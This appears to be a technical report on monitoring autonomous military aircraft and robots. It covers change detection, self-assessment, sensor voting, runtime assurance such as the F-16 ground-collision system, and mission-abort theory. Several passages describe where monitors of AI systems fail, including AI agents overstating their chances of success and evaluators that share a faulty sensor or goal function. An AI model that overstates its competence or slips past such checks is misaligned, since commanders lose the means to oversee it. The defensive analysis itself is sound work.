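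The older versions had the same weakness as Wald's test. The bets lose money while the system runs normally, and winnings after a change must first make up those losses. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the resulting delay in detection can grow in proportion to how long the system ran normally. Their remedy, which resembles Page's, is to start a new set of bets at every observation. In one simulation, this cut the delay by a factor of about 350 when the change came late.

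For large samples, their detection delay approaches the logarithm of the required average time to a false alarm, divided by a measure of how much the data differ before and after the change. They prove that no method can do better. In the 40-site example, that measure is the 0.31 gain per site, so the formula gives the same 16 sites as CUSUM at a threshold of 5. But CUSUM starts with the two success rates, while the conformal method has to learn normal performance from the mission, and 40 sites may not be enough. The conformal method would also miss a fault present from take-off, because the data would look consistent throughout.

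A change in the weather can still set off a conformal alarm. *WATCH* (2025) addresses this with a version that adapts to mild changes, raises an alarm for severe ones and helps to identify the cause. Someone still has to tune such methods for each system. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a conformal monitor on software that screens text for harmful content. One setting detected every change for one type of model but only 57 to 77 per cent of changes for another, and raising the setting to detect more would have slowed detection.

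### Machines that assess their own proficiency

A performance estimate based on results can show a problem only after results have gone wrong. Researchers have therefore looked for earlier signs, mostly by having the machine check whether the conditions it depends on still hold.

The best documented of these methods is assumption-alignment tracking, which Cao, Gautam and colleagues developed with funding from the US Office of Naval Research and describe in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (2023). The designers first list the assumptions built into the robot's software, such as that the camera image is clear or that the wheels drive straight. For each assumption they can test, they write a small program called an alignment checker. Progress checkers measure how far the task has got, to cover assumptions the designers missed.

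During a task, the method compares the checkers' current readings with those from past runs and finds the most similar cases. It uses them to correct the planner's forecast:

$$\text{predicted total time} = \text{time elapsed} + \text{planned time remaining} \times \eta$$

The factor η (eta) is the time the rest of the task took in those similar cases, divided by the planned time. If η is 2, the robot will probably need twice the planned time for the rest of its task. Since each past case gives its own η, the method can also estimate the probability that the robot will finish before its deadline.

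Cao and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots navigating mazes and a real robot arm sorting blocks. In one set of mazes, the more often the checkers found a broken assumption, the longer the robot took, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. Alignment checkers usually predicted failure earlier than progress checkers.

The more revealing tests changed conditions partway through a task. When the researchers added camera noise after 60 seconds, the estimate based on alignment checkers dropped at once. The estimate based on progress took much longer to drop because it still included the robot's good first minute. When they damaged a wheel more severely than in any training run, the alignment checkers detected the broken assumption, but the method kept predicting success for a long time because its training data included no similar case.

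In another test, a person kept moving the blocks just before the arm could grasp them. The checker meant to detect moving objects did not work properly, so the alignment estimate stayed high, but the progress checkers predicted failure within 30 to 40 seconds. Enemy interference with a mission is more like this person's interference than like camera noise, which is a good reason to keep measuring results even when every internal check looks fine.

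The checkers also take a lot of work to build. For one maze robot, the self-assessment took more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the software that drove it. Israelsen and Ahmed, in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024), doubt that designers could ever list all the assumptions behind a complex system, and note that a system can also succeed through luck, for example when an opponent has a mechanical failure. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao et al., 2023) adds a second assessment that estimates whether the first assessment's prediction is correct.

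*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a robot that predicts what it should observe next and reassesses its chances of completing the task when its observations differ too much from the prediction. This saves computation, but it works only as well as the robot's model of the world.

DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, launched its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme because autonomous systems could not alert their human partners when weather or lighting was affecting their competence. DOT&E's *CAML* (2023), from the Pentagon's test office, describes using a system's assessment of its own competence to plan missions and decide how much autonomy to grant it. According to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*, the first software that BAE Systems delivered under the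 programme could detect when a system was in an environment it had not been trained for. This warning is useful, but a system can still perform well in an unfamiliar environment or fail in a familiar one.

Asking an AI model how it is doing works less well. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks and had a second copy of each model judge how likely the work was to succeed. These estimates averaged 61 to 77 per cent, but the true success rates were 22 to 35 per cent. For two of the models, confidence fell during most runs, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. An alarm based on falling confidence would therefore have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones.

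Newer models have since replaced those three, but the newer ones that Yang and colleagues tested were also too optimistic. Their stated confidence was at least somewhat higher when they were right than when they were wrong, so it could help an operator choose which reports to check first.

Other researchers train a separate monitor to watch the robot. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that checks for both observations unlike those in successful runs and unusual uncertainty about the robot's next action. The monitor learns only from successful runs, which is an advantage for weapons because it avoids the need to collect hundreds of examples of failure. Across five tasks, it caught 91 per cent of failures, on average about 30 per cent of the way into the run. It also raised an alarm in 35 per cent of successful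 runs. If one run in ten failed, 100 runs would produce about 9 correct alarms and 32 false ones.

A stricter threshold cut false alarms to 16 per cent of successful runs, but it caught only 72 per cent of failures, and on average not until 47 per cent of the way into the run. These measured results show the same trade-off that theory predicts for CUSUM.

Unlike the more sensitive threshold, the stricter one has a mathematical guarantee on false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) derives a similar guarantee, which holds only if new runs come from the same conditions as the runs used to set the threshold. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that changes in the environment, operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors can all violate that assumption. A combat mission could easily involve all four.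 The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so it gives a commander no assurance that the monitor will catch a failure.

Monitors can become nearly useless on unfamiliar tasks. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) compared monitors on the tasks they were trained on and on new ones, using a score where guessing gets 0.5. One common method, which measures how far the robot's internal state is from those in successful runs, fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on the new tasks. Another fell from 0.76 to 0.64. The monitor that Park and colleagues propose did better on both kinds of task. Still, a commander should ask which missions a monitor has been tested on before taking the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well.

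## Detecting faulty components and forbidden actions

A monitor that counts mishandled sites needs about half an hour to detect that the 40-site aircraft's success rate has fallen from 90 to 60 per cent. Checking the components directly can be much faster. A failing fuel pump shows up in its pressure reading within seconds, possibly before the aircraft reaches its first site. The monitor can also check for forbidden actions early, because the system has to choose an attack before carrying it out.

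### Tests, timers and votes

Most military electronics test themselves. In a built-in test, a component sends a known signal through its own circuits and compares the output with the expected result, usually at power-up and again during operation. The test finds only the failures its designers thought of. A camera with ice on its lens would probably pass, because its circuits still work.

A watchdog timer detects software that has stopped. The timer counts down from, say, 100 milliseconds, and the software has to reset it before it reaches zero. If the software freezes, the timer runs out and restarts the computer or switches to a spare. The timer doesn't detect a program that produces wrong answers on schedule, because that program keeps resetting it.

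*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes similar checks on the data that pass between components. Software can detect a missing "heartbeat", a regular signal that a component is still running, and check that each value lies within a reasonable range. The range check would reject an altitude of minus 4,000 metres but accept one that is wrong by 200 metres.

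Spare sensors can catch the smaller error. Suppose the aircraft is flying at 1,500 metres and its three altimeters read 1,502, 1,497 and 1,740 metres. The designers allow for differences of up to 30 metres between readings. The 1,740 reading differs from both of the others by much more than that, so the software ignores it and uses the middle reading, 1,502. An average of all three would have been about 80 metres too high.

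If another altimeter fails later in the flight, voting no longer works. The software can detect that the two remaining altimeters disagree, but it can't identify which one is wrong.

Voting among three altimeters is much less reliable when some failures share a cause. If each altimeter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a mission, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 in a million. If 5 per cent of failures have a cause that affects all three altimeters at once, the chance rises to about 53 in a million. Shared causes account for nearly all of that risk, so adding a fourth altimeter of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

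Such causes are ordinary. Altimeters that work by air pressure must be set to the pressure at sea level. If the ground crew enter a figure that is 12 hectopascals too high, all three altimeters will read about 100 metres too high. When the aircraft is flying at 1,500 metres, they will agree on a reading of around 1,600.

The usual remedy is to use different kinds of sensor. Satellite navigation measures height without using air pressure, so its reading would differ from the altimeters' by 100 metres. If the software gave every sensor one vote, however, the three altimeters would outvote the correct reading. Designers therefore have to count independent sources of error rather than sensors.

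Model-based detection does not need a duplicate sensor. Software predicts what a sensor should read, based on the aircraft's commands and the laws of motion, and subtracts this prediction from the measurement:

$$\text{residual} = \text{measured value} - \text{predicted value}$$

Suppose ice blocks the port that supplies outside air to all three altimeters, and the aircraft then descends at 5 metres per second. All three readings stay at 1,500 metres, so voting detects no fault. The predicted altitude keeps falling, and after six seconds the residual reaches the alarm limit of 30 metres. A lower limit would shorten this delay but cause more false alarms from gusts that the model does not include.

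The wrong pressure setting would escape this check too. The prediction starts from a reading that is already 100 metres too high, so the prediction and the later measurements contain the same error. Slow drift can also go unnoticed. If the software corrects its prediction to match the altimeter once a minute, an altimeter that drifts by one metre a minute will be wrong by 120 metres after two hours without ever producing a residual of more than one metre.

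### One power fault, several lost systems

On 6 May 2023, an F-16 took off from Osan Air Base in South Korea and flew into cloud. About 11 seconds after take-off, it lost part of its electrical power. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the main horizon display still moved when the pilot moved the controls, but its values were wrong and it gave no failure warning. It showed the nose 20 to 60 degrees above the horizon, while the standby display showed the nose pointing down.

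The pilot compared the displays several times but could not work out the aircraft's true position. He ejected 710 feet above the ground, less than three minutes after take-off. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) describes the standby display as inaccurate too. If so, comparing the two displays could not have shown him the true position.

The same article lists the aircraft's automatic ground-collision avoidance system among the equipment that failed within 30 seconds. The power fault therefore disabled both the instruments the pilot needed and the system that might have saved him when they failed. In December 2023, another F-16, flying from Kunsan Air Base in South Korea, crashed in bad weather after its navigation system and the backup both failed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024).

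A model-based check might have helped in the May crash. A little over a minute after the power loss, the displayed pitch jumped up 18.2 degrees in less than a second while the pilot was commanding the nose down. Software that compared the display with his commands could have flagged the mismatch about 80 seconds before he ejected.

The aircraft had detected part of the problem. The flight recorder shows that a built-in test registered bad navigation or air data and that this fault stayed on record for the rest of the flight. But the pilot had no indication that he should disregard the main display. His training had covered instruments that froze or failed completely, but not ones that kept working and gave wrong readings.

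### Faults that improve the score

A pilot in cloud had a second display to make him suspicious, but the commander in the TNO framework relies on the system's own performance estimate. A faulty sensor can corrupt both this estimate and the mission, because the system uses the same picture of the world to choose its actions and to judge their results.

Suppose the 40-site aircraft's navigation receiver drifts by two kilometres before the aircraft reaches the first site. The aircraft then photographs 40 patches of empty desert and finds no radar vehicles. Its log records 40 sites handled correctly, which is better than the predicted 36. If ten of the sites contained a radar vehicle, the aircraft missed all ten and was right about the other 30 only by luck, so its true performance was 75 per cent, not the estimated 100.

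Lowering the alarm threshold cannot help, because the fault raised the estimate. An operator who reviews the images may also miss the fault, since a photograph of empty desert labelled "site 12" looks like a correct result unless the operator knows what site 12 should look like. A second aircraft with its own receiver would be a better check, unless the same jamming had misled both.

Information from before the mission can also expose the fault. If planners expected a radar vehicle at a quarter of the sites, a healthy aircraft that recognises nine in ten such vehicles has only about a 5 per cent chance of finding none at its first 12 sites. Finding none after 36 minutes would therefore be suspicious, although the enemy might have driven the vehicles away.

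Designers can check for this weakness before the mission by listing the sensors used for each action and those used for the performance estimate. Where the lists are the same, the estimate offers almost no protection against a sensor fault.

### Working sensors and unfamiliar scenes

Software trained on examples to recognise vehicles can fail even when every component works. It typically divides its confidence among a fixed set of classes. If those classes are "radar vehicle", "lorry" and "empty site", it has to put a combine harvester under a tarpaulin into one of them, and may assign high confidence to the result. Built-in tests would find no fault, and three copies of the same software would give the same answer.

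Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warn that accuracy declines as conditions in a war diverge from those in the training data, for example when an army changes its uniforms. They offer no measurements, but their argument is plausible because an enemy has good reason to change how its forces look.

Detectors for unfamiliar input usually measure how far a new image lies from the training images in the software's internal representation, or check whether several separately trained models disagree about it. Such detectors can be unreliable, as the robot experiments described earlier show. In the 2026 comparison by Park and colleagues, a distance-based method did hardly better than guessing on new tasks.

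Error rates from robot tasks may not carry over to aerial images, but they give a sense of the workload. A monitor with the same rates as the one Römer and colleagues tested on robots in 2025 would flag 91 per cent of unfamiliar scenes and 35 per cent of familiar ones. If 4 of the 40 sites contained something unfamiliar, an aircraft that aborted at the first flag would typically get no further than the third site.

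A more practical response is to hold fire at that site and send the image to an operator, who would have to judge about 16 images in two hours. Only about four would show something unfamiliar. In roughly three missions out of ten, at least one unfamiliar scene would still go unflagged.

A good decoy is even harder to detect because it looks like the training data. A plywood copy of a radar vehicle could score as more familiar than a real one covered in mud.

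### Written limits and safety margins

A runtime monitor detects breaches by checking a system's behaviour against written limits while the system operates. The 40-site aircraft might have to stay inside its area, fly above 300 metres, and attack only radar vehicles and only within a two-hour period. The simplest monitor reports whether the aircraft is within each limit. A more useful one also calculates the margin by which it is inside the limit.

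Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, express limits on a fighter aircraft in this way. For a minimum altitude, the margin is the current altitude minus the minimum. For a boundary, it is the distance still to go. The overall margin is the smallest of them:

$$h = \min(h_{\text{altitude}},\; h_{\text{boundary}},\; \ldots)$$

The value of *h* is positive when the aircraft is within every limit and negative when it has broken at least one. Margins measured in metres and minutes are not directly comparable, so designers have to put them on a common scale. Singletary and colleagues convert the distance to the boundary into the time the aircraft would take to reach it.

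Distance alone can mislead because a moving vehicle needs room to stop or turn. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit the wall but certainly will. For an aircraft in a level turn, the radius depends on its speed *V*, its bank angle φ and gravity *g*:

$$R = \frac{V^2}{g \tan\varphi}$$

At 100 metres per second and a bank of 45 degrees, an aircraft's turning radius is about 1,020 metres. If the aircraft is flying straight at a boundary three kilometres away, it will cross in 30 seconds, but it has to start turning within about 20 to stay inside. During the last ten seconds, a yes-or-no monitor would still report that the aircraft was inside its area, although the aircraft could no longer avoid leaving.

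Wind blowing towards the boundary shortens the time further. The aircraft needs about 16 seconds to turn parallel to the boundary, and a wind of 20 metres per second would push it another 320 metres in that time. The monitor also needs its own position source, because a drifting receiver would make the margin look larger or smaller than it is.

To enforce the limit on targets, the monitor can check that the label "radar vehicle" is on the permitted list, but it cannot check that the label is correct. If the recognition software labels a lorry as a radar vehicle, the attack passes the check.

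### Comparing an action with its alternatives

Written limits still permit many bad decisions. An aircraft could stay inside its area and above its minimum altitude while it wasted the whole mission. An independent evaluator would check for this by using the mission goal function to compare the value of the chosen course of action with that of the best one available:

$$\text{gap} = \max_{c} V(c) - V(c_{\text{chosen}})$$

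In the earlier example, the high plan scored 0.82 and the low plan about 0.77. If a programming error made the system choose the low plan, the evaluator would find a gap of about 0.05. A gap near zero would mean the choice matched the commander's stated priorities.

The evaluator can compare the planner's choice with a few simple alternatives, such as holding fire or flying home, instead of repeating the planner's whole calculation. If one of these alternatives scores much higher, the choice was poor.

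The method fails if the evaluator and the planner rely on the same false information, for example if the weather sensor is stuck on "clear" while the aircraft is flying into cloud, and the system chooses the high plan.

| Weather used by the evaluator | Value of high plan | Value of low plan | Gap for choosing the high plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, from the faulty sensor | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Cloud, from a separate source | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.08 |

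The evaluator detects no problem when it uses the same sensor as the planner, but it detects a gap of 0.08 when it uses its own weather source. As with two altimeters, a disagreement does not show which source is wrong. If the evaluator's source were faulty, the evaluator would report an equally large gap for a correct choice of the low plan.

A shared goal function causes a similar problem. If the function rewards the aircraft for skipping second passes, the evaluator will also reward skipping them, and the gap will stay at zero even when the aircraft destroys the lorry.

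*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a simpler check, which tests whether a high-level command leaves the rest of the mission possible, including completing the remaining checkpoints, avoiding restricted regions and staying within the remaining budget. The check does not look for the best action. According to the paper, earlier work mainly concerned the safety of the vehicle itself, such as avoiding collisions.

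The same check would also work for the 40-site aircraft. After 25 sites, it has 105 minutes of planned flying left: 45 for the remaining 15 sites and 60 for the flight home. A command to circle for 20 minutes would not break any boundary, but the aircraft would then have to skip about seven sites or use its fuel reserve. A monitor could work this out from a clock, a fuel gauge and a map, without calculating the value of destroying a radar.

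### Letting a simple controller take over

If a monitor only raises an alarm, someone has to act on it, and 20 seconds may not be long enough. Runtime assurance adds automatic intervention. In its standard form, the Simplex architecture, a complex main controller normally runs the system while a monitor checks whether the system is approaching a limit. If it gets too close, a switch transfers control to a simple backup controller that engineers trust. The backup might only level the wings and climb.

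The monitor has to hand control to the backup while the backup can still recover the aircraft. Many designs therefore simulate the recovery repeatedly during flight. If the next command would put the aircraft where the recovery would break a limit, the backup takes over before the aircraft carries out that command.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that this arrangement separates safety from the complexity of the main controller. Engineers can replace a planning program, or use a neural network that nobody knows how to verify, without repeating the safety analysis of the backup. The protection covers only the limits that the monitor checks, so a backup that reliably prevents crashes would not stop the system from attacking the wrong vehicle.

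The standards body ASTM has an industry standard for runtime assurance, F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to showing at the design stage that a complex function is safe. It also covers off-the-shelf functions that their makers did not develop to traditional aerospace standards.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the standard allows several backups, such as separate ones for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. These can conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit a hill and also cross a boundary, a system that handles the most urgent danger first may avoid the hill by crossing the boundary. Designers must set the order of priority before the flight, and for an armed aircraft near a border that decision is partly political.

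Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler version on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Instead of switching abruptly, their software blends the pilot's commands with those for a safe turn. The safe turn's share of control is

$$\lambda = e^{-\beta h}$$

where *h* is the smallest margin the aircraft would have if it began the turn now, and β sets how late and how sharply the software intervenes. Far from any limit, the share is almost zero and the pilot notices nothing. When the margin reaches zero, the share is 100 per cent.

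The pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the software passed all 14 planned tests. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits but exceeded its g-force limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded differently from the simplified model, which also left out wind. When the pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down near it.

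A pilot who tries to break the rules is a good substitute for a faulty planner, because the software filters commands the same way, whatever their source. But the tests didn't include bad sensor data, so they provide little evidence of how the software would perform if it had the wrong position for the aircraft.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has used runtime assurance on F-16s since 2014. It is meant to prevent pilots from flying controllable aircraft into the ground, which accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*.

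Auto GCAS uses satellite navigation and a digital terrain map to predict where the aircraft would go if a recovery started now. If this path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control once the aircraft is clear, so it aborts the manoeuvre without ending the mission.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him three times to recover. The instructor had identified the problem correctly and in time, but the unconscious pilot could not respond. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up at about the third call, and it recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

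The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose all its protection.

In 1995, researchers studied how late Auto GCAS could start a recovery by having pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. The system therefore acts after an alert pilot would have pulled up.

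Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the count at 12 pilots and 11 F-16s, and states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. The individual rescues are persuasive evidence that the system works, especially those of unconscious pilots, but a count of saves does not show how often it failed to act.

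Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits a version of the software with saving three F-22s, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one of those saves. In one of the disputed cases, the software sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself, so nobody can be sure what he would have done without the alert.

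The May 2023 crash shows the system's main weakness. The requirements forbid an automatic recovery if a supporting component has failed, because a system with a wrong horizon might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. A navigation fault therefore removes the protection just when the pilot's instruments are also unreliable. An autonomous aircraft would have no pilot to eject or look for a gap in the cloud, so its backup would need sensors and power that the main system does not use.

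### Limits that simple checks can and cannot enforce

Auto GCAS works because terrain is fixed and mapped, instruments can measure height, and software can use the laws of motion to predict the aircraft's path a few seconds ahead. Boundaries, minimum altitudes, time limits and fuel reserves have similar advantages, so a small program can check them, and engineers can test that program thoroughly.

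No sensor can measure whether a person is a civilian, and protection under the law of armed conflict depends on what people do as well as who they are. A soldier who surrenders gains protection while still in uniform, and a civilian who joins the fighting loses it for as long as they take part. A monitor checking a system's judgement on this would need recognition software about as complex as the system's own. If both were trained on similar images, they would tend to make the same mistakes.

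A recognition score also provides no usable margin for deciding when a backup controller should take over. A score of 0.93 does not mean that the system is a safe distance from an error, and no law of motion predicts the score five seconds later.

Designers can instead use conditions that a sensor can measure, as the CAPTOR mine did with depth. On land, a monitor could block attacks near listed schools and hospitals, but the list would not include a factory where families took shelter last week.

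A rule to hold fire whenever a heat-sensing camera detects a person within 100 metres would protect those families if they were outdoors. It would also block most of the 40-site aircraft's intended attacks, because radar vehicles have crews. If the commander relaxed the rule to allow up to three people, the aircraft would be permitted to attack a lorry with a driver in the cab.

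## When aborting is better than carrying on

A commander who receives an alarm still has to decide whether to end the mission. The alarm may be false. Even if it is correct, aborting gives up whatever the mission had left to achieve, and the aircraft has to fly home with the same fault.

Reliability engineers call the study of this choice mission-abort theory. They assign a cost to a failed mission and to a lost machine, estimate how likely each is if the commander aborts or carries on, and recommend the option with the lower expected cost.

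### Counting failures, shocks and warnings

Myers (2009), in *Probability of Loss Assessment of Critical k-Out-of-n:G Systems*, studied systems with spare components, such as an aircraft that has several identical flight computers and needs only some of them. After a set number of failures, the aircraft aborts and enters a recovery phase, which it also has to survive. Calculating the probability of loss is unusual here because the length of the flight depends on whether and when the aircraft aborts. Karimi, Tavangar and Finkelstein (2025), in *New Optimal Mission Abort Policies for Coherent Systems Using Signature*, credit Myers with proving that such abort policies lower the overall chance of losing the system.

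Suppose an aircraft has three flight computers and needs only one, and each fails at a rate of 0.1 per hour. Two have failed, and three hours of flying remain. The last computer has a 26 per cent chance of failing before landing if the aircraft carries on, but only about a 10 per cent chance if the aircraft aborts and can get home in an hour.

Rodrigues, Cavalcante and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical modelling of mission-abort policies*, the first systematic review of the field, found a 1974 paper that had applied a similar rule before Myers, to the computers on crewed flights. Interest grew only in 2018, when researchers began to consider external damage as well as failed components. *Optimal Mission Abort Policy for Systems Operating in a Random Environment* (2018) covers machines exposed to shocks, the field's term for external impacts such as lightning strikes, hits from ground fire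 or bursts of interference. In many of these models, each shock the machine survives leaves it weaker.

Under the usual rule, the machine aborts if it suffers a set number of shocks before a set time. After that time it carries on regardless, because little of the mission is left. *Optimal mission abort policy for the heterogeneous two-component system* (Levitin and Finkelstein, 2026) still uses this rule. In one example, hackers attack two servers that are processing the same data. If the loss from corrupted data on one server was at most a tenth of the loss from failing the whole task, the best policy was never to abort. If it was nine-tenths, the best policy was to abort after the first attack if that attack came in the first 26 per cent of the planned time. When the rescue took longer, this period was shorter, because there was more time for another attack during the rescue.

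They also recommend not starting a mission if the expected losses under the best abort policy exceed the loss from not attempting it. That would give a military commander a reason to veto the plan.

Abort rules based on shocks depend on an accurate count of the shocks. Luo, Xing and Levitin (2025), in *Optimal mission aborting under imperfect shock detection*, point out that detectors miss real shocks and report false ones. Signals about the machine's condition can be wrong in the same ways. Sun, Hu and Ye (2025), in *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring*, say that earlier abort rules using such signals ignored false and missed alarms. Their policy depends on the probability that the machine is defective, which a decision-maker can estimate from imperfect monitors like those described earlier.

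### A choice with three hours left

The 40-site aircraft can illustrate, with invented figures, how such a probability leads to a decision. A failed mission carries a penalty of 1 and the loss of the aircraft a penalty of 5. A defective aircraft fails at a rate of 0.5 per hour, so it has a 39 per cent chance of crashing within an hour. A healthy one never fails. The return takes one hour, and *p* is the probability that the aircraft is defective.

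If the commander aborts, the mission has certainly failed, and a defective aircraft may still crash on the way home:

$$\text{cost of aborting} = 1 + 5p\,(1 - e^{-0.5}) \approx 1 + 1.97p$$

If the commander carries on, there is a cost only if the aircraft crashes. With *t* hours of flying left, including the hour home, the expected cost is

$$\text{cost of carrying on} = 6p\,(1 - e^{-0.5t})$$

The 6 covers both the aircraft and the mission. This follows Sun and colleagues, who count a mission as failed if the machine finishes its work but is lost on the way home.

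With three hours left, the aircraft has just reached its first site, and carrying on costs 4.66*p*. The two costs are equal when

$$p = \frac{1}{4.66 - 1.97} \approx 0.37$$

The commander should abort if the probability of a defect is above the break-even point. At 30 per cent, carrying on is still the better choice, although few people would want to fly in an aircraft with that chance of a defect.

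With 1.2 hours left, the aircraft has four sites to go, and the expected loss from carrying on is only 2.71*p*. Even if the commander is certain of the defect, the expected loss is 2.97 from aborting and 2.71 from carrying on, so aborting is never worthwhile. It would lower the chance of a crash from 45 to 39 per cent but give up the whole mission.

For a known defect, the comparison comes down to the extra flying. The aircraft has to survive an hour in the air on either choice, so that hour cancels out. The commander should abort if the chance of surviving the time beyond it is less than

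$$\frac{5}{5+1} = \frac{5}{6}$$

A defective aircraft has a five-sixths chance of surviving for 22 minutes. By this calculation, aborting is no longer better than carrying on once the aircraft is within 22 minutes of finishing, with about seven sites left.

The threshold of 0.37 with three hours left assumes that the decision is final. In practice, a commander could wait for a few more readings and then abort, which makes carrying on somewhat more attractive when the defect is uncertain. The threshold would therefore be higher, by an amount that depends on how quickly better evidence arrives.

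More importantly, the example also treats the mission as all or nothing. If the aircraft has already sent back its results from 36 sites, an abort gives up only the last four, a loss of 0.1 instead of 1. The threshold is then about 0.30 with 1.2 hours left, compared with about 0.33 halfway through the sites. So the advice never to abort late in a mission is much better suited to a delivery, which is worth nothing until the parcel arrives, than to a search that produces results along the way.

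### Normal, defective or failed

Sun and colleagues model the choice as one made repeatedly throughout the mission instead of once. In their model, a machine is normal, defective or failed. It can pass from normal to defective and then to failed, or fail without warning. Failure is visible, but nobody can directly observe whether a working machine is normal or defective.

A sensor gives readings at regular intervals, and a reading is more likely to look bad if the machine is defective. After each one, the decision-maker updates the probability of a defect, then aborts or continues until the next reading. The researchers find the best policy by working backwards from the end of the mission. At the last reading, they compare the expected loss from aborting with that from continuing, for every possible probability of a defect. They use these results to find the best choices at the previous reading,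 and so on back to the start.

In the simplest version, each type of transition happens at a constant rate, and the best policy divides the mission into up to three stages:

| Stage | When to abort |
|---|---|
| Early | The probability of a defect is above a threshold |
| Middle | The probability is within a band whose upper end is below certainty |
| Late | Never |

As in the worked example, the late stage arises because so little of the mission is left that aborting hardly shortens the flight. Sun and colleagues prove that this stage, which may have zero length, also exists under broader conditions, as long as a defect never becomes less dangerous with time. The proof does not apply if a defect is most dangerous soon after it appears.

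In the middle stage, surprisingly, the best response to an almost certain defect is to carry on. Sun and colleagues explain that a machine in very bad condition will probably fail on its way home too, so aborting sacrifices the mission and saves little. A rule to always abort once someone confirms a defect would therefore be wrong.

However, the theorem allows the middle stage to be empty, as it is in the worked example. With a much worse defect, which has a failure rate of 3 per hour, the aircraft has only a 5 per cent chance of reaching home. If four sites are left and the defect is certain, the expected loss is 5.75 for aborting and 5.84 for carrying on. Aborting saves very little, as the explanation predicts, but it is still better, because the aircraft must fly the same dangerous hour home either way and visiting the four sites first adds to the danger. The result is therefore not general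 advice to carry on with an aircraft known to be defective.

Constant rates are convenient but often unrealistic, because they imply that a machine that became defective an hour ago is no closer to failure than one that became defective a minute ago. Sun and colleagues avoid this by dividing the defective condition into many short steps, between 20 and 50 in their main tests, so that the policy can account for how long the defect has probably existed. They prove that as the steps become finer, the policy's cost approaches the lowest possible cost.

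### A drone inspecting power lines

The method was tested on a simulated fixed-wing drone that inspects mountain power lines eight kilometres from its base. The drone takes 25 minutes to reach the lines, inspects them for 135 minutes, and needs at most 25 minutes to return if the flight is aborted. Losing the drone costs 2,000, and failing the mission costs another 2,000.

Once a minute, software compares the drone's measured speed and rotation with what they should be and shows a green or a red light. The light is red 26 per cent of the time for a healthy drone and 90 per cent of the time for a defective one, so a single red light is weak evidence of a defect. If the probability of a defect starts at 10 per cent, one red light raises it to 28 per cent and a second raises it to 56 per cent.

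Real drones fail too rarely for a useful comparison, so the researchers made defects much more common in the 10,000 missions they simulated for each policy. In the harder of two settings, defects came in two kinds. About half led to a crash after roughly half an hour on average, and the rest took more than two and a half hours.

| Policy | Cost per mission | Missions completed | Drones lost |
|---|---|---|---|
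| Full model | 1,116 | 68.8% | 24.6% |
| Abort when the predicted remaining life is too short | 1,249 | 67.0% | 29.4% |
| Abort after a set number of red lights | 1,293 | 62.1% | 26.8% |
| Cruder model with constant rates | 1,295 | 62.4% | 27.2% |

In every 1,000 missions, the full model completed about 64 more than the cruder one and lost about 25 fewer drones. Both results improved because the full model timed aborts better, not because its policy was more or less cautious overall. Its timing was better because it distinguished a defect that had probably lasted an hour from one that had just begun.

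Using the cruder model cost 16 per cent more in this setting. Sun and colleagues describe the extra cost as near 20 per cent, but the highest figure for this model in their results is about 17 per cent, when a failed mission costs four times as much as a lost drone. When a failed mission costs only a quarter as much as a drone, the difference is about 1 per cent. In the easier setting, where all defects develop in a similar way, it is 5 per cent. The benefit of the full model therefore depends heavily on the machine and on how much a failed mission costs relative to a lost drone.

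Sensor accuracy made surprisingly little difference. When the researchers raised the rate of false red lights from 5 to 30 per cent, the full model's costs rose by less than 2 per cent, because a new reading arrives every minute and a few mistakes soon average out.

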